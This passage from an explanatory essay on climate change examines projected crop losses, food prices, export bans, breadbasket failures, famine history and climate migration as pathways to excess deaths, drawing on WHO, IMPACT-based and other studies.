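The largest losses are in rich breadbaskets such as the US Midwest, where a mild climate has given farmers little reason to prepare for heat. Under high emissions, yields fall by 41% in the richest regions and 28% in the poorest. The poorest regions lose so much mainly because of cassava, a root crop that many poor families grow for themselves. Cassava yields fall by 40% in sub-Saharan Africa.

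*Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* (2025) projects that with only 1.5–2°C of warming, some cropland near the equator would have a climate in which people now grow none of the 30 crop types studied. Farmers there would have no existing example to copy, although crops might still grow.

### From harvests to prices and trade

When harvests shrink, prices rise. Farmers then plant more land and use more fertiliser, consumers buy less or switch foods, and traders move grain to where it sells for more. Food supply therefore usually falls by less than yields do.

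Calorie figures show how much room there is for such changes. Hultgren and colleagues estimate that each degree of warming cuts production of six crops by 550 trillion kilocalories (kcal) a year, or 4.4% of the present total. That implies present production of more than 4,000 kcal per person per day, well above what people eat, because much of the harvest feeds animals or becomes fuel.

The team also gives the loss per degree as 120 kcal per person per day. Solomon Hsiang, a senior author, said that 3°C of warming would be "like everyone on the planet giving up breakfast". This comparison assumes that everyone would lose the same amount of food, but rich people would pay more and keep eating, while some poor families would lose more than the average. The 120 kcal figure is also hard to reconcile with the total of 550 trillion kcal a year, which is about 184 kcal a day for each of today's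 8.2 billion people. Getting 120 requires about 12.6 billion people, which is close to the SSP3 population in 2100.

Both main estimates of deaths use IMPACT, an economic model from the International Food Policy Research Institute. It calculates how the production, prices and trade of dozens of foods adjust. Its most important assumption is about future income, because a country that can't grow enough food needs money to import it. Those imports come from a few places. According to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*, the main breadbaskets produce 56% of the world's wheat and 56% of its maize.

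### From food supply to hunger

The WHO estimated how many people go hungry using a method from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, because the average food supply doesn't show this. The method assumes that food intake within each country follows a skewed bell curve, and counts everyone below a minimum requirement as undernourished.

Suppose a country has 2,500 kcal of food per person per day, people need at least 1,800, and food is shared about as unequally as in many poor countries. The method then counts 17% of people as undernourished. If the average falls by 4%, to 2,400 kcal, the share rises to 20%, an increase of about 18% in the number of undernourished people.

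The WHO assumed that food would be shared as unequally in 2050 as it is now. If higher prices hit the poor hardest, as they usually do, the number of hungry people would rise by more than the WHO estimated.

### From stunting to child deaths

The WHO's 2014 report, *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change*, next estimates how many children under five are stunted, meaning much too short for their age. In its model, about 60% of stunting comes from causes other than lack of food, such as dirty water and repeated diarrhoea. The model uses income and inequality to represent these causes.

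Stunted children are more likely to die of many diseases. The WHO used a relative risk of 1.6 for moderately stunted children and 4.1 for severely stunted ones, compared with other children. Because only some children are stunted, the attributable fraction also depends on how many are in each group:

S = share moderately stunted × (1.6 − 1) + share severely stunted × (4.1 − 1)

attributable fraction = S / (1 + S)

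The WHO's figures for eastern Africa show how the calculation works.

| Eastern Africa | 2030, no warming | 2030, with warming | 2050, no warming | 2050, with warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately stunted | 19.8% | 20.3% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| Severely stunted | 10.8% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Child deaths due to stunting | 332,000 | 360,000 | 153,000 | 179,000 |

Under the formula, stunting accounts for 31.2% of all child deaths in 2030 without warming and 33.7% with it. That difference of 2.5 percentage points, applied to about 1.1 million child deaths, gives the region's 28,000 added deaths. Most of the increase comes from severe stunting because its relative risk is high.

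The relative risks are the most doubtful part of this step. They come from eight low-income countries, where stunted children also tend to live in poorer homes and further from a clinic. The estimates were adjusted for such differences, but if the adjustment was too small, the WHO's toll is too high.

In the WHO's projections, deaths from undernutrition depend much more on economic growth than on warming. The regional figures for 2050 add up to about 101,000 extra deaths from warming if growth stops, 85,000 in the central case and 37,000 if growth is fast. Without any warming, stunting would kill about 1.9 million children in 2050 if growth stops and 270,000 if it is fast. That difference, about 1.6 million deaths, is about twenty times the central estimate for warming.

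The WHO's uncertainty ranges are wide, but they cover only stunting and its link to deaths. They leave out errors in the climate, crop and trade models because the researchers lacked the information to include them.

### From diets to adult disease

Food also affects deaths among adults who have enough to eat. In *Global and regional health impacts of future food production under climate change*, Springmann, Mason-D'Croz and colleagues (2016) estimated how changes in diet and body weight would alter deaths from heart disease, stroke, cancer and other causes among people aged 20 and over. They projected 529,000 added deaths in 2050, with a 95% confidence interval of 314,000 to 736,000.

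| Change due to warming | Effect on deaths in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Less fruit and vegetables | +534,000 |
| More underweight people | +266,000 |
| Fewer obese people | −225,000 |
| Fewer overweight people | −35,000 |
| Less red meat | −29,000 |

The rows don't add up exactly to the total because the risks overlap. The changes in body weight nearly cancel out, so almost all the net deaths come from people eating less fruit and vegetables. As with heat and cold, the people who benefit are mostly different from those who are harmed. Underweight is the largest risk in Africa and in the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India. China has the most deaths, mainly because people there eat less fruit and vegetables.

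In the projection, the average person eats only 15 grams less fruit and vegetables a day, about a tenth of an apple. The figure of half a million deaths depends on two weak estimates. Crop models don't simulate most fruits and vegetables, so the researchers inferred the effects of warming from similar crops. The health risks come mainly from studies that follow people with different diets, and people who eat more vegetables often also smoke less and exercise more. The studies try to correct for this, but even a small remaining error matters when the change in diet is so small.

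The headline figure also uses RCP8.5. Under RCP4.5, which is closer to current policies, the estimate is 376,000 deaths. Unlike the WHO's estimate, it hardly changes with economic growth, probably because growth reduces deaths from childhood infections much faster than deaths from heart disease.

The two estimates cover different age groups, so they don't count the same deaths twice. But both rely on the IMPACT model, so an error in it would affect both.

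### Deaths not averted

Neither estimate projects that the world will have less food than now. Suppose 100 children in a district now die of undernutrition each year. By 2050, growth would cut that number to 40 without warming, but only to 45 with it. In the model, climate change accounts for the five extra deaths a year, even though 55 fewer children would die each year than now.

Springmann and colleagues find the same pattern among adults.

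| | 2010 diets | 2050, no warming | 2050, with warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food available per person per day | 2,800 kcal | 3,100 kcal | 3,000 kcal |
| Deaths in 2050, compared with 2010 diets | – | 1.9 million fewer | 1.4 million fewer |

Warming cuts the expected gain in food by about a third and the expected reduction in deaths by 28%. The 529,000 deaths are those that better diets would have prevented in a cooler climate.

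These are still excess deaths, but the study does not project that famine will spread, which a headline about half a million deaths from lost food production could suggest. But hunger could rise in the poorest countries if their incomes stagnate, even while global food supply grows.

### What newer crop projections imply for deaths

The death estimates predate the best crop studies. Hultgren and colleagues estimate lost calories and economic costs, but not deaths. Their results can't simply be converted into a death toll, because markets would make up part of the lost production.

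Springmann and colleagues used the same generation of climate models as the 2014 crop projections. The newer process-based results are worse for maize, soybean and rice, which would probably raise the death toll, but better for wheat, which would lower it. If the statistical estimates for wheat are right, wheat would not offset the other losses. Lower expected emissions would reduce the toll, although they make little difference to crops before 2050. On balance, the newer evidence suggests somewhat larger food losses than the older studies assumed, but it doesn't provide a new estimate of deaths.

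### Objections from both sides

Some critics think such estimates are far too low. The crop models behind them mostly leave out new pests and diseases, and the WHO's estimate also leaves out farmland that the sea floods or makes too salty. Springmann and colleagues leave out damage to fisheries and the effect of heat on livestock.

The most important omission may be the income that farming families lose when their crops fail. They lose food as well, and have less money to buy it just as prices rise. IMPACT can miss this because it tracks the food supply of whole countries. Live Science cites a World Bank estimate that climate change could push more than 100 million people into extreme poverty by 2030. The WHO's results depend heavily on income, so even a modest loss of income among the poorest could add many deaths.

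Others argue that the estimates are too high because people have repeatedly grown more food than pessimists expected. Trade is a weak basis for this objection, since IMPACT already includes it. Plant breeding is a better basis because Jägermeyr and colleagues keep crop varieties and farming methods as they are now, and Hultgren and colleagues can measure only the adaptations that farmers already use.

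*Modeling impacts of faster productivity growth to inform the CGIAR initiative* uses IMPACT to examine what would happen if crop yields grew 25% faster than expected. If the expected growth were 1% a year, growth of 1.25% would make yields about 6% higher than expected after 25 years. That would offset most of the 8% loss that the Hultgren team projects for 2050.

But better seeds would also raise yields in a world without warming. They would save many lives by reducing hunger. The death estimates, however, measure the extra deaths caused by warming, and better seeds would reduce those only to the extent that fewer people lived close to starvation. Seeds bred to withstand heat would reduce them directly.

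## Simultaneous harvest failures and famine

In 1988 a drought cut US crop production by 29%. The country grew about a fifth of the world's crop calories, so the global harvest fell just over 5.5% below its trend. This was the largest global loss in records from 1961 to 2023, according to *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026).

The Hultgren team projects a bigger loss from warming, about 8% by 2050, but it comes slowly enough for farmers to plant more land and for breeders to improve seeds. After a failed harvest, though, people have to get through the year on what is left. A simultaneous harvest failure, meaning large crop losses in the same year in several major producing regions, which researchers call breadbaskets, could leave a larger shortfall than the one in 1988.

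### Why small shortfalls cause large price rises

People need roughly the same amount of food whatever it costs. If bread doubles in price, a well-off family keeps eating bread and saves on something else. Farmers would like to sell more at the higher price, but they can't harvest another crop for months. So prices have to rise a lot to close a small gap between supply and demand.

Economists describe these responses with elasticities. A demand elasticity of 0.05 means that a 1% rise in price cuts consumption by 0.05%, and a supply elasticity of 0.1 means that it raises production by 0.1%. The economists Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated values close to these in 2013 from world data on maize, wheat, rice and soybean. For small changes:

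price rise = shortfall / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

A 5% loss therefore raises prices by 5% / 0.15, or about 33%. At that price, buyers use 1.7% less and farmers produce 3.3% more, which together make up the missing 5%. The formula slightly understates large changes, and the rise is 41% if both elasticities stay constant as the price climbs.

Stocks and trade policy change the result.

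| Case | Calculation | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% loss | 5 / 0.15 | 33% |
| 5% loss, with stocks covering 2% | 3 / 0.15 | 20% |
| 5% loss, with export bans holding back another 3% of importers' supply | 8 / 0.15 | 53% for importers |
| 5% loss, before farmers can respond and with no stocks | 5 / 0.05 | 100% |

Food stocks can make up for a bad harvest, but only for a limited time. Jehn and colleagues cite estimates that if all food production stopped, the world's stores would run out in just under a year and Africa's in about six months. Wheat would run out in two or three months if production stopped when stocks were at their lowest point of the year. Real shortfalls are much smaller, but stores would already be lower if a second bad harvest followed. Governments that own full granaries may also refuse to sell.

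### Export bans in 2007–08 and 2010–11

Between 2006 and 2008, the international price of maize rose by 83%. Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine banned maize exports to protect their own consumers, while importing countries made foreign grain cheaper to buy, which raised demand. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018) attributes about a ninth of the rise to these policies. The policies contributed more to the rises in wheat and rice prices.

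Rice is the clearest case, because its price roughly tripled within months without a major harvest failure. India and Vietnam restricted exports, and importers such as the Philippines hurried to buy before supplies ran short. The price fell once traders expected more rice to reach the market, partly from Japan's unused stocks. An export ban protects a country's own people at the expense of others, and several bans at once can create a shortage on the world market that the harvest alone would not have caused.

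In 2010 heat and drought ruined much of Russia's wheat, and the government banned exports that August. The world price of wheat roughly doubled in less than a year. Rice prices stayed fairly stable because harvests were good and the big exporters kept selling. Weather was one of several causes in both episodes. Tigchelaar and colleagues also list biofuel policy, grain stock policy and conditions in financial markets.

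Changes in world prices only partly reach local markets. Across 82 countries, domestic maize prices moved about 63% as much as international ones, so a 33% rise on the world market raises domestic prices by roughly 21%. A family that spends 40% of its income on maize would then lose about 8% of its buying power. Families that grow more than they eat can gain from high prices, but only if their own crop survives. For this reason, a harvest failure in South Asia or Africa does far more harm to poor people than an equal loss in Europe or North America.

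### The chance that breadbaskets fail together

Estimates of the chance of simultaneous harvest failures depend above all on what counts as a failure. *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure* (Gaupp, Hall and colleagues, 2019) used a low threshold, counting a region as at risk when its weather was as bad as the weather that usually goes with the worst quarter of harvests. For wheat, the yearly chance of such weather in every breadbasket at once rose from 0.3% in 1967–1990 to 1.2% in 1991–2012. The chance rose less for maize (0.8% to 1.1%) and soybean (1.7% to 2%). For rice it fell from 21.2% to 11.8%, mostly because of changes in sunlight.

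A joint failure by this definition need not be a catastrophe. Gaupp and colleagues calculated that it would reduce the maize harvest by at least 25.9 million tonnes, less than half of the 55.9 million tonnes lost in 1988. The minimum for wheat, 18.8 million tonnes, is also about half of the largest past loss. Soybean is the exception, with a minimum of 12.6 million tonnes, compared with 7.2 million tonnes lost in one of the worst past years.

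*Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure under 1.5 and 2 °C* (2019), by the same group, projects that the risk of multiple failures for maize rises from 6% at 0.85°C of warming to 40% at 1.5°C and 54% at 2°C. Tigchelaar and colleagues used a stricter test, which required losses of more than 10% in the same year in all four of the largest maize exporters, the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine. These countries supply 87% of global maize exports.

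| Maize failure | Recent climate | 1.5°C | 2°C | 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple breadbaskets (Gaupp and colleagues) | 6% | 40% | 54% | – |
| More than 10% in all four top exporters (Tigchelaar and colleagues) | Near 0 | – | 7% | 86% |
| More than 20% in all four top exporters (Tigchelaar and colleagues) | Near 0 | – | 0.1% | 46% |

The 7% comes from multiplying the chances for four countries. With 2°C of warming, the yearly chance of a loss above 10% is 69% in the United States, 39% in Brazil, 50% in Argentina and 52% in Ukraine. If the weather in each country is independent of the others, the chance that all four have such a loss in the same year is 0.69 × 0.39 × 0.50 × 0.52, or about 7%.

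Tigchelaar and colleagues measure these losses against present-day yields, so their figures combine bad years with the gradual decline in the average harvest. With 4°C of warming, average US maize production falls by 46%, and a year only 10% below today's level would be unusually good. Most of the 86% therefore reflects the long-term trend, and adding it to the gradual losses would count the same harm twice. The calculation also leaves out new heat-tolerant varieties. It measures warming from 1980–1999, which was already about half a degree warmer than the nineteenth century, so its "2°C" is nearer 2.5°C on the usual scale.

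Even a failure that meets the stricter test would remove a modest share of the world's food. The United States, China, Brazil and Argentina grow 68% of all maize. If each lost exactly 10% of its crop, the world would lose about 7% of its maize, or roughly 2% of the calories in the six crops that the Hultgren team studied. To exceed the loss of 1988, the failure would have to be much larger or also affect wheat or rice in the same year.

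### Linked weather and gaps in the models

Weather in distant regions is partly linked. The jet stream, a band of fast wind high above the middle latitudes, sometimes bends into large waves that stay in place for days or weeks, bringing prolonged heat to one region and constant rain to another. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* (Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues, 2023) compared maize and wheat harvests in years with and without such waves. North America and western Europe both had below-trend harvests in 6 of the 15 years with more than one wave of a particular type, and in 5 of the 20 years without that wave. Joint below-trend harvests were therefore 1.6 times as likely in the years with waves, although with so few years the figure for any one pair of regions is rough.

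Climate models reproduce the waves well but underestimate the surface heat and drought they cause. In years with several of these waves, actual yields across the regions averaged 2–3% below normal, while yields simulated from climate models were hardly affected. Crop models did better in several regions when Kornhuber and colleagues gave them observed weather, so much of the error comes from the climate models. Projections that rely on these models may therefore miss some of the worst years. But Kornhuber and colleagues found no agreement among the models that the waves will strengthen or cause more joint failures as the world warms.

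Two studies from 2026 examined drought rather than harvests. *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) estimates the chance of a year in which the share of the world's maize land in drought beats the old record by at least 5 percentage points. On a path close to current policies, the chance of at least one such year is over 28% by 2055 and 52% by 2099, though individual models range from 32% to 80% for the longer period. The 28% chance is spread over thirty years, so it comes to about 1% a year. Without a drying trend, the chance by 2055 would be about 3%.

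In about 73% of these global records, no single region had a drought that far beyond its own record. Instead, several regions had a fairly bad year together. Brazil, Europe and the United States drive the increase, while Argentina, China and India dry out little and could supply grain when the others fall short.

Limiting warming to 2°C would not rule out severe drought in the breadbaskets. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 climate models at 2°C of warming. Ten projected more drought in the breadbaskets than the average model does at 4°C, while many others projected almost no increase. Disagreement between models therefore matters more for this risk than the difference between 2°C and 4°C. Bevacqua and colleagues note that researchers still need to check whether the extreme models are physically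 plausible. Neither study gives the chance of a lost harvest, because irrigation can protect crops in dry soil.

### Joint failures in the harvest records

Long harvest records are less alarming so far. In *Climate variability and simultaneous breadbasket yield shocks*, Anderson, Baethgen and colleagues (2023) collected yields from 25 countries back to 1900 and divided the main growing areas into nine breadbaskets for each crop. Since 1930, at least three breadbaskets have lost more than 10% of their yield at once in about 10% of years for maize and 18% for wheat. Five or more have done so in only 1.1% of years for maize and 2.3% for wheat.

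These joint losses were rarer in 1975–2017 than in 1931–1975, even though harmful weather became more common. *Observed trends in multiple breadbasket yield shocks* attributes the decline to lower risks from causes other than climate in nearly every breadbasket, and to fewer very cold days and changes in rainfall, which offset the greater danger from heat in many of them. Shocks are now fewer, but climate accounts for a larger share of them. The evidence for wheat is mixed, because *Larger-scale ocean-atmospheric patterns drive synergistic variability and world-wide volatility of wheat yields* reports that joint losses became more frequent in the last two decades it covers.

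Gaupp and colleagues' projection for maize is hard to reconcile with these records. Linear interpolation between their figures for 0.85°C and 1.5°C gives a risk of about 30% at today's 1.3°C. Part of the gap comes from how failure is defined, since bad weather doesn't always ruin a crop. Anderson and colleagues still expect simultaneous maize failures to become more common as the world warms, because both statistical and process-based models project an increase. They also suggest that recent decades may turn out to have been unusually stable.

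### From hunger to deaths

Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) estimated how many more people would go hungry in a year of extreme weather that comes about once a century. In 2050, 20–36% more people would face hunger in such a year than under median climate change if emissions are high, and 11–33% more if emissions are low. If 500 million people would be hungry in an ordinary year, the high-emissions range means another 100–180 million. South Asia would need about three times its present food reserves to cover the shortfall.

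That figure is not a death toll. More than 600 million people are undernourished today, ten times the number who die each year from all causes. Hunger statistics count people whose diet is just below the minimum the same as people far below it. Most families short of food sell animals, take children out of school or skip meals, and survive. Deaths rise steeply when people eat very little for months, especially when they crowd into camps where measles and cholera spread.

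Even the number of hungry people is hard to estimate in a crisis. In 2009 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that high prices and the recession had raised the total above a billion. It later revised its method, and most of the increase disappeared.

As a rough calculation, suppose extreme weather makes 150 million more people hungry for a year. If their death rate rises by 1 to 10 per 1,000, between 150,000 and 1.5 million more people would die. Crop models can't narrow this range, because the rise in the death rate depends on clinics, clean water and whether help arrives.

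Under the international classification that UN agencies and aid groups use, a famine involves at least two deaths per 10,000 people every day, along with extreme hunger and widespread child malnutrition. At that minimum death rate, a famine would kill about 7% of the population in a year, so it would have to cover about 1.4 billion people to kill 100 million in that time. The 2011 famine in Somalia, one of the worst of this century, killed roughly 260,000 people.

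### Politics, war and famine

Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) changed how scholars think about famine. It examined the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. By Sen's calculation, Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime inflation had raised the price of rice beyond what farm labourers and fishermen could pay, and the colonial government was slow to help. Sen, an economist, concluded that people starve when they lose the means to get food, which can happen even when there is enough of it. He later argued that no major famine had occurred in a working democracy with a free press, because governments that face voters and newspapers have strong reason to respond to one.

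Alex de Waal, who has studied famines for decades, puts more weight on deliberate acts. By his count, large famines have killed more than 100 million people since 1870, and most of those deaths involved war, conquest or governments that took or blocked food. China's famine of 1959–1961 alone killed tens of millions. Harvests fell, but officials also seized grain from villages based on inflated harvest reports and kept exporting it. Famine deaths have dropped sharply since then, even though the world's population has more than doubled. War caused the famines declared in Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025.

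This record is a strong reason to doubt any estimate that converts lost tonnes of grain directly into deaths. But nearly all the famines in it were local. Bengal could in principle have bought rice elsewhere, and a modern government can avert famine by importing food or giving people money to buy it. In a global shortage, though, one country's extra imports leave less for the rest. Sen's argument about democracy is also limited to famines within a country. Voters may punish a government for letting them starve, but rarely for banning exports that foreigners need to survive. India, for example, was a democracy when it restricted rice exports in 2007.

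The Second World War is the closest thing to a test. Food per person fell by 5–12% worldwide, according to estimates that Jehn and colleagues cite, and many European countries lost 20–40% of their production. The historian Lizzie Collingham estimates that about 20 million people died from hunger and related disease during the war. Most of them lived under siege, blockade or occupation, or in colonies such as Bengal. Britain, which had relied heavily on imported food, rationed it and avoided starvation.

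Sen and de Waal's argument therefore largely holds for the largest global shortage of the past century. Who starved depended on power and policy, although there was also less food. The peacetime loss of 1988 was about as large as the lower estimate for the war and caused no worldwide famine. Nobody has observed a global loss of 10% or more without a world war, so applying the argument to such a loss is an extrapolation. The export bans of 2007–08 are a reason to doubt that governments would cooperate.

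### How large a loss would kill hundreds of millions?

The six major crops yield more than 4,000 kcal per person per day, about twice the 2,100 kcal that aid agencies plan for. If people could eat all of it and shared it equally, production could fall by about half before the average dropped below that level. Beyond that point, each further loss of 1% of today's output would remove enough food for roughly 160 million people.

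Food is never shared equally, and people can't eat all the maize grown for feed, so mass starvation would begin well before half the harvest was lost. A loss of only 5% would remove as many calories as 800 million people need. At the other extreme from equal sharing, if the poorest absorbed that entire loss while wealthier people kept consuming as before, hundreds of millions could in principle starve. Real outcomes lie between equal sharing and this extreme, depending mostly on trade and relief.

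Research on nuclear war shows the same thing. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight, and after a large war the land could cool by around 10°C. Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated the effects on crops, livestock and fish. In the smallest war they simulated, between India and Pakistan, crop calories fall by 7% on average over five years, and about 255 million people are without food by the end of the second year. In a war between the United States and Russia, calories fall by about 90% at the worst point, and the number without food exceeds five billion.

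The 7% loss is only slightly larger than the loss in 1988, but its effects in the simulation are far worse because it lasts for years and all international food trade stops. Countries that depend on imports then run out of food, however much grain others hold. About a quarter of the world's food is traded between countries. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that many countries could lose 50–100% of their food imports in a catastrophe that blocks sunlight. The figure of 255 million deaths therefore describes what could happen if trade collapsed, not what a 7% harvest loss would do in an otherwise normal world.

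Among the possible effects of warming, a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation might come closest to a shock on this scale. These currents carry warm water north and keep Europe mild. Without them, northern Europe would become much colder and drier, and tropical rains would shift. Ritchie and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the share of Great Britain's land suited to growing crops would fall from 32% to 7%, mostly for lack of rain. A 2021 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that a collapse combined with 2.5°C of warming could roughly halve the world's land suited to wheat and maize.

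Losing suitable land is not the same as losing an equal share of food, because farmers can irrigate, switch crops or move production. They would probably have decades to adapt, because the currents would take that long to weaken fully. Jehn and colleagues call the research on this preliminary. But if the OECD's figure is roughly right, a collapse could bring food production near the range where hundreds of millions of people could die even with some trade.

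Other climate projections fall well short of that. The largest sudden crop loss on record is 5.5%, and a climate shock twice as large would still leave more than 3,700 kcal of crops per person per day. Projected declines of 30–40% apply to particular crops or regions by 2100, mostly under emissions that now look implausible. They also come on top of decades of rising yields. In a bad year in the next few decades, hundreds of thousands or a few million people could plausibly die. Hundreds of millions of deaths would also require a breakdown in trade.

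### Animal feed, rationing and food aid

People eat 55% of crop calories directly. Most of the rest goes to feed and fuel, and redirecting a ninth of it to people would cover a 5% shortfall in the whole harvest. Countries diverted feed to people in both world wars, and so did China during its famine. High prices also free up feed, because farmers slaughter animals they can't afford to feed. But mills and transport have to adapt, and as long as rich consumers can outbid poor ones, much of the grain will still go to livestock. Governments can speed up the change by suspending rules that require biofuel in petrol.

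Rationing limits what the wealthy can buy, so the same supply feeds more people. It works best where officials know who lives where and can control what shops sell. Many of the places most at risk don't meet these conditions, so cash or free food for the poorest families is more practical there.

The amount of food needed for famine relief is small compared with world production. A person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year to get 2,100 kcal a day. Feeding 100 million people for a year would therefore take 22 million tonnes, about 2% of a normal world maize harvest. At $400 a tonne, the grain would cost around $9 billion, plus delivery. But prices would be high in the year when aid agencies needed the most grain, so a fixed budget would buy less.

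Getting food to people is often harder than buying it. In Somalia in 2011, drought and high world food prices hit people already living through a civil war. The armed group al-Shabaab had expelled many aid agencies from the south, and donors held back money because they feared it would reach the militants. Most of the deaths occurred in areas that aid workers could barely enter.

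## Displacement and armed conflict

Hunger, floods and heat can drive people from their homes, and the journey to a crowded camp is also dangerous. Some researchers expect warming to cause more wars. Most estimates leave out deaths from displacement and war, but some of the largest totals depend on them.

In arguments about displacement, people often mix up the number exposed to dangerous conditions, the number who move and the number who die. Published figures for exposure run to billions, and those for migration to tens or hundreds of millions. There is no comparable figure for deaths, so people are tempted to derive one from the other two. Spratt (2026), in *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C*, reasons from exposure to displacement to deaths, and concedes that any figure "can only be a guesstimate".

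### Up to 216 million internal migrants

The World Bank's *Groundswell Part II* (Clement, Rigaud and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known migration figure. It projects that slow changes in climate could lead up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050. That is almost 3% of the population of the six regions it covers. Sub-Saharan Africa would have the most migrants, about 86 million, and North Africa would have the most relative to its population, 9%.

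The team used a gravity model, which assumes that large and nearby places attract more people than small and distant ones. The model divides each country into grid cells 14 kilometres across. Water supply and crop yields also affect how attractive a cell is, and the rising sea makes some coastal cells uninhabitable. The team used population changes between 1990 and 2010 to estimate how strongly people respond to these conditions. It then projected the population of every cell to 2050, once with climate impacts and once without.

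The number of climate migrants is the difference between the two projections. If a district would have 100,000 people in 2050 without climate impacts and 90,000 with them, the model counts 10,000 migrants, although some may be people who would have moved in but now go elsewhere. The model can't show why any one person moves, or whether they leave with savings and a job offer or with nothing. *New Climate Migration Modelling Puts a Human Face on Climate Impacts* (de Sherbinin, 2021), written by one of the lead authors, calls the term "climate migrants" imprecise and says the real numbers will almost certainly differ from the projected ones.

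The 216 million is the top of the range in the worst of three scenarios, which combines the deep inequality of SSP4 with the high emissions of RCP8.5. The lowest estimate across the scenarios is 44 million. The model leaves out people who cross a border or flee a sudden disaster, and it doesn't cover most rich countries, the Middle East or small island states. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre counted about 46 million displacements by disasters in 2024, mostly from storms and floods. Fewer than 10 million people were still displaced by disasters at the end of that year, because most go home within weeks or months.

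### The human climate niche

The exposure figures in the billions come from research on the "human climate niche", the range of climates in which most people have lived. In *Future of the human climate niche* (2020), Xu, Kohler and colleagues found that for about 6,000 years people have clustered where the average yearly temperature is roughly 11–15°C, with a smaller cluster in the warmer monsoon region around India. They projected that within 50 years, warming and population growth would leave one to three billion people outside this niche.

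"Future of the human climate niche" (2020) projected that 3.5 billion people would live with an average temperature of at least 29°C in 2070, counting nights and winters. Only 0.8% of the world's land is that hot now, mostly in the Sahara. The projection combines the high emissions of RCP8.5 with the fast population growth of SSP3, and assumes that nobody moves away.

*Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (Lenton, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise for 2.7°C of warming, close to the warming expected under current policies, and measured exposure in three ways.

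| Measure | Recent climate | 2.7°C, around 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| People living at an average of 29°C or more | 62 million | 2.1 billion |
| People outside the niche because of warming | 624 million | 2.7 billion |
| People outside the niche because of warming and population growth | about 700 million | 3.7 billion |

Only the top row uses a fixed temperature limit. For the other rows, the researchers compare where people live with where they would live if population were still distributed across temperatures as it was in 1980. A person can therefore fall outside the niche because their town has warmed from a temperature at which many people used to live to one at which fewer did. The largest figure also includes people who are exposed only because populations are growing fastest in hot countries, and Lenton and colleagues call it an upper estimate.

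People outside the niche do not necessarily have to move or die. More than 600 million people are already outside it by this measure, and most of them still live where they did. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 250 million people live outside their country of birth for any reason. They write that their result "cannot be interpreted as a prediction of migration", because people can adapt and many things besides climate affect the decision to leave. The niche also partly reflects geography. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research quantifying the impact of increased average temperature*, Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute points out that many people live at these temperatures because large river deltas happen to be there.

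The exposure is still dangerous. Lenton and colleagues find that places with an average temperature of 29°C have more than 75 days a year above 40°C. But projections of temperature deaths already include the people in these places, so a separate death toll for "people outside the niche" would count many of those deaths twice.

### People who cannot move

Moving costs money, and a drought that gives herders reason to leave may also kill the animals they would have sold to pay for the journey. Clement and colleagues call people who can't leave a very dangerous place "trapped populations", and their model doesn't count them.

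The economists Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri tested this in 2016 with migration data from 115 countries between 1960 and 2000. In middle-income countries, more people moved abroad or from the countryside to cities as temperatures rose. In the poorest countries, fewer people made either kind of move, probably because heat had cut farm incomes and left people unable to afford to move. In 2022 Hélène Benveniste and colleagues projected that by 2100 climate change would reduce emigration among the world's poorest people by more than 10% in a middle-of-the-road scenario.

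Low migration therefore doesn't always mean that few people will die. People may stay because irrigation and clinics keep them safe, but they may also stay because they have sold everything and can't afford to leave. In that case, many may die without appearing in migration statistics.

### Death rates among displaced people

Aid agencies regularly survey deaths in emergencies. Heudtlass, Speybroeck and Guha-Sapir (2016), in *Excess mortality in refugees, internally displaced persons and resident populations*, compared 1,759 survey estimates from 1998–2012 with the normal death rate in each country. Among people displaced within their own country, the median death rate was 2.5 times normal. Among people who had stayed at home it was 1.5 times normal, and among refugees who had crossed a border it was about normal for the host country.

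Refugees may do better because their camps have food and clinics, but Heudtlass and colleagues can't rule out that flaws in the data explain the difference. They expect most of the excess deaths to be among people who stayed at home, because those people far outnumber the displaced. Most of the surveys come from Sudan, Somalia, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people were mainly fleeing war, so the ratios may not hold for people who leave a failing farm in peacetime.

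Death rates in camps also change quickly. Adam, Garba and colleagues (2025) tracked deaths in 57 Mogadishu camps, where most residents had fled drought, conflict or floods (*Community-based mortality surveillance among internally displaced vulnerable populations in Banadir region, Somalia*). *Implementation and utilisation of community-based mortality surveillance* gives rates for camps in eastern Chad.

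| Camps | Early deaths per 10,000 people a day | Later deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| Mogadishu, displaced Somalis | 2.33 (October 2022 to early 2023) | 0.64 (May–November 2023) |
| Kerfi, displaced Chadians | 2.1 (July 2007) | 0.3 (November 2008) |
| Farchana, refugees | 0.9 (June 2004) | 0.2 (July 2008) |

For comparison, Somalia's national rate between droughts is 0.33–0.38. The early rate in Mogadishu was more than six times normal, but within months it had dropped to less than twice normal. Applying the early rate to several years would greatly overstate the toll.

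To tell whether displacement killed people, researchers have to compare the death rate among those who moved with what it would have been if they had stayed. Of the 722 deaths that Adam and colleagues recorded, about 17% happened before the family left home and another 17% on the journey. Reaching a camp with food and a vaccination team probably saved lives in some families. Severe malnutrition was the leading cause of death, so separate tolls for displacement and hunger would count some of the same deaths.

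### From migrants to deaths

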